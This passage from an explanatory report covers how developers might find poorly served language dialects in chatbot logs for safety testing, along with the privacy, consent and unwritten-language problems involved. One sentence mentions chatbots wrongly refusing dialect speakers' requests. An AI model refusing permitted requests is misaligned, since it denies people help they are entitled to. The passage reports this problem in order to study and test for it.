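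Another approach is to collect messages that language-detection software can't confidently label. Many of these will be ordinary sentences that are valid in several dialects, like the Arabic for "Where is the key?" The search will also miss messages that the software confidently mislabels. Oh and colleagues asked 17 models to identify nine kinds of English, and the best averaged only about 70%. Qwen3-235B recognised Canadian English 15% of the time and called it American 69% of the time. Software can also mistake an unmapped variety for its larger neighbour.

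Users can also report problems directly. They can name their own language variety and explain what the model misunderstood, which a cluster can't reveal. Reports are probably better at exposing wrongful refusals than harmful answers, because someone who asked for help with a crime and got it has little reason to report it.

All three sources are convenience samples. Dobbie and colleagues warn that the relationship between such a sample and the whole population is unknown. People who get poor answers in dialect may switch to the standard variety or stop using the chatbot, so the varieties it handles worst could be the rarest in its logs, and a variety with no messages may still be one that people need.

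### Privacy, consent and unwritten varieties

Searching for rare dialects also finds small groups of people. A cluster might contain a dozen users from one valley, and its location combined with a question about an illness could identify one of them. Painter and colleagues warn that others could misuse dialect-sensitive models to infer where people come from or which group they belong to.

A developer should therefore ask users before analysing their dialect, since agreeing to use a chatbot doesn't imply consent to that analysis. It should ignore clusters below a minimum number of people and use the rest only to decide where to recruit writers. It can then pay local writers to produce new prompts, so nobody's private messages end up in a test.

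Individual consent may not be enough, because a map of a minority's dialect could help a hostile government find its speakers. DialUp acknowledges that a language community may have needs that mainstream language technology doesn't serve. Some communities may prefer not to be mapped, and a coverage report can record that a region is untested without publishing details about its speakers.

Many varieties would be missing from a map of messages even if everyone agreed to take part, because many languages are not written. Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky put the number of written languages at 3,800, and DialUp puts the total number of languages at roughly 7,000. Speakers of unwritten languages may type in a second language, but they can talk to a voice assistant in their own.

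For these varieties, recordings can replace text at every step. A fieldworker can record a short word list, and software can calculate distances from the sound, as Shim and Plank did in Italy. Generated speech is a poorer substitute. *Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation* (Mitsumori, Mizumoto and Fujita, 2026) used a language model to rewrite sentences in dialect and a synthetic standard-language voice to read them aloud. Compared with adding synthetic standard speech, adding this speech to the training data raised translation scores by about 0.9 points for Japanese and German dialects and not at all for Chinese ones. The voice also sounds non-native, and the method needs a language model that can write the dialect, which is unlikely to exist if hardly anyone has written the dialect down. A safety test would need speakers to record the requests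 themselves, working from pictures or a spoken description instead of a script.
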